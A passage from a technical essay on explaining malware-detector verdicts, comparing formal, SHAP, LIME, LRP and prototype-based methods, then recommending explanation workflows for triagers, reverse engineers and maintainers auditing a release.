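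Some researchers avoid approximation by using logic to derive formal explanations. A formal explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the verdict, whatever values the other features take. *Extending XReason* (2025) compares these explanations with LIME's and SHAP's rankings on intrusion data. It finds average correlations of only 0.18 with LIME and 0.14 with SHAP, and concludes that the formal method is more correct.

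A low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a verdict can have several formal explanations. In the invented detector, a set of features guarantees the malicious verdict for the flagged app if the app's score would stay above zero even if it lacked all other positive features and had the launcher icon. Three sets do this with no unnecessary features, and each contains the texting permission and two of the other three positive features. A formal method that returns one of these sets omits a feature that LIME would correctly list.

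In *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025), a logic-based method gave more consistent explanations than SHAP for attacks of the same kind and identified features important to known attacks that SHAP had missed. This makes logic-based methods promising for maintainers. However, both comparisons used network traffic, and the results may not hold for malware detectors, which may have thousands of features.

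### Conflicts between the criteria

Brevity conflicts with a full account of the verdict. A tool could stop listing features once removing the listed ones would flip the verdict. For the invented app, it would list only the texting permission. That is enough for a triager to ask why the app sends texts, but the maintainer would not see the advertising library. A compromise is to show the permission at +1.2, all other features together at +1.4 and the bias at −1.5. This is still short, and the reader can see that much of the score comes from other features.

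Vendors have good reasons to hide a network's parameters, but this limits their customers to black-box explanation methods, which are less faithful to the detector. Warnecke and colleagues suggest training a copy on the detector's verdicts and applying a white-box method to the copy. The copies' top ten features overlapped with the original's by about 70% for the Android detector and 55% for the PDF detector. However, this method requires unlimited queries and amounts to the model extraction that vendors want to prevent.

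Designing a detector to be readable can make it less accurate. XSEC, a system by Shreekumar and colleagues, learns typical patterns for each class, called prototypes, and a small set of features to compare with each one. The closest matches determine both the verdict and the explanation, so the explanation takes almost no extra time and never varies for the same file and model.

XSEC's accuracy on PDFs was 98.95%, compared with 99.85% for an ordinary neural network, a loss its developers describe as minimal. But its false-alarm rate was 0.7%, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary network. A million harmless PDFs would therefore produce 7,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, although this estimate is rough because the test produced so few errors. Using 20 prototypes per class instead of ten removed the false alarms in the test but made the explanations slightly less faithful. XSEC is also less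 transparent than Drebin, because a neural network still compares the selected features with the prototypes.

### From goals to methods

The table combines these measurements with the evidence from earlier sections. The last column shows whether people have tested each choice or whether it rests on interviews or computation.

| Reader and goal | Suitable method | Main drawback | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
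| Triager: informativeness | Similar past cases and up to three features in plain words | A similar file may have a different purpose | Interviews and usage logs; no test of decisions |
| Experienced analyst: informativeness | Counterfactual, with a confidence figure and a short reason | More effort; the change may be impossible in a real file | Experiment with 24 people on simulated alerts, without a no-explanation group |
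| Reverse engineer: informativeness | Attribution grouped by function, followed by reading the code | Needs a detector that works on code | Computation, plus feedback from five analysts |
| Incident responder: causal insight into the attack | Logs and sandbox records instead of an attribution | Takes longer to collect | Interviews |
| Maintainer: causal insight into the model | Integrated gradients or LRP for neural networks, TreeSHAP for decision trees | Related features share or hide credit | Computation only |
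| Maintainer: trustworthiness | Surrogate tree, attributions for many files and tests on later files | A readable tree can leave out shortcuts | Computation, plus expert inspection of features |
| Maintainer: confidence | A method without random sampling, applied to near-identical files | A stable explanation can still be wrong | Computation only |
| Buyer or outside auditor: trustworthiness | LIME repeated several times, or a white-box method on a copy | Both may differ from the real model | Computation only |
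| Developer of a new detector: all four goals | A model readable by design, if its error rates are acceptable | Possibly more false alarms | Computation only |

Only the recommendation for experienced analysts is based on an experiment in which people used the explanations to make decisions, and half of the participants were students. There is especially little evidence on whether feature attributions help people make decisions. Bhusal and colleagues interviewed one malware expert about the PDF explanations, then rated their actionability, or usefulness for making a decision, as low to medium.

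### A triager with a minute

If the detector is a neural network similar to Drebin+, integrated gradients takes about a tenth of a second to explain why it flagged the Android app, so the tool can compute the explanation before a triager opens the alert. The tool should show the explanation on the main alert screen, since analysts in the live study rarely opened a separate program to see one.

The display needs only a few lines. It could show that the permission to send texts contributed most to the verdict, give the combined contribution of everything else, and link to two or three similar apps that colleagues have investigated. The triager can then spend the minute checking whether the app has a reason to send texts. If it is a torch app, the triager should escalate the alert. If it is the company's approved messaging app, and colleagues closed an identical alert last week after checking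 the code, the triager can probably close this one. If a minute is not enough, the alert needs a longer investigation, however convincing the display looks.

The tool should save the explanation in the ticket so that the next analyst sees the same reasons. It should show reasons more sparingly for files the detector labels harmless, because analysts in the phishing experiment missed many malicious emails after seeing a false all-clear.

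### A reverse engineer with an afternoon

For a reverse engineer, sparsity matters more than speed. They can wait an hour for LEMNA, but would then have thousands of instructions to read. On one app, LEMNA marked 2,048 features, while LRP marked 14, few enough to look up one by one.

The app belonged to the GoldDream family, and the important instructions were in the function that intercepts texts and calls. The malware saves the information in local files and later sends them to a server. From this function, the reverse engineer can trace where the files go, find the server's address and look for other code that uses it. A tool such as FINER could rank whole functions instead of single instructions, and a language model could draft a description for the reverse engineer to check against the code.

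Warnecke and colleagues already knew what GoldDream does when they examined the explanations for it. Recognising known behaviour in 14 instructions is easier than working out unknown behaviour from them. The reverse engineer should therefore treat the marked function as a starting point and leave time to examine code that the detector did not use, especially code that makes network connections or runs other programs.

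If the detector uses summary features like EMBER's, an analyst's time is better spent on the disassembled program and a sandbox recording than on the feature attribution.

### A maintainer auditing a new release

A maintainer needs explanations for a whole collection, so small differences in speed add up. At the measured times for Drebin+, explaining all 129,013 apps in the Drebin dataset would take about 18 minutes with LRP and four hours with integrated gradients. The sampling version of SHAP would take almost two weeks, not counting the time to create and score the altered copies.

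Before relying on an explanation method, the maintainer can test it by replacing the network's learned parameters with random numbers and computing the explanations again. Researchers have found that some methods produce nearly the same output for the randomized network, so these methods cannot reveal what the trained network has learned.

Nobody can read 129,013 explanations, so the maintainer needs a selection. Warnecke proposes a procedure that finds typical and unusual ones:

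1. For each explanation, calculate the average distance to its nearest neighbours, for example the ten most similar explanations.
2. Treat explanations with very small averages as typical and those with very large averages as outliers.
3. Show the most typical explanation first, then repeatedly pick the typical one that differs most from those already shown. Do the same for the outliers.

The maintainer can stop when new examples no longer add anything. A typical explanation represents many files, so an artifact in it probably affects many verdicts. An outlier may come from a wrong label or a faulty feature. The procedure compares every pair of explanations, which takes about eight billion comparisons for the Drebin dataset, so a random sample is more practical.

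The maintainer should also run the previous release on the same files. Integrated gradients and LRP don't use random sampling, so with the same baseline, any difference between the two sets of explanations comes from the model. If the advertising library has moved from tenth place to second, for example, the maintainer can look for a change in the training data, such as a new source of harmless apps without adverts.

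A surrogate tree gives a quick overview of the release, but the maintainer still has to test it on later files, as described earlier, before approving it. If the release does worse on those files than the previous version, the maintainer should hold it back even if every explanation looks sensible.
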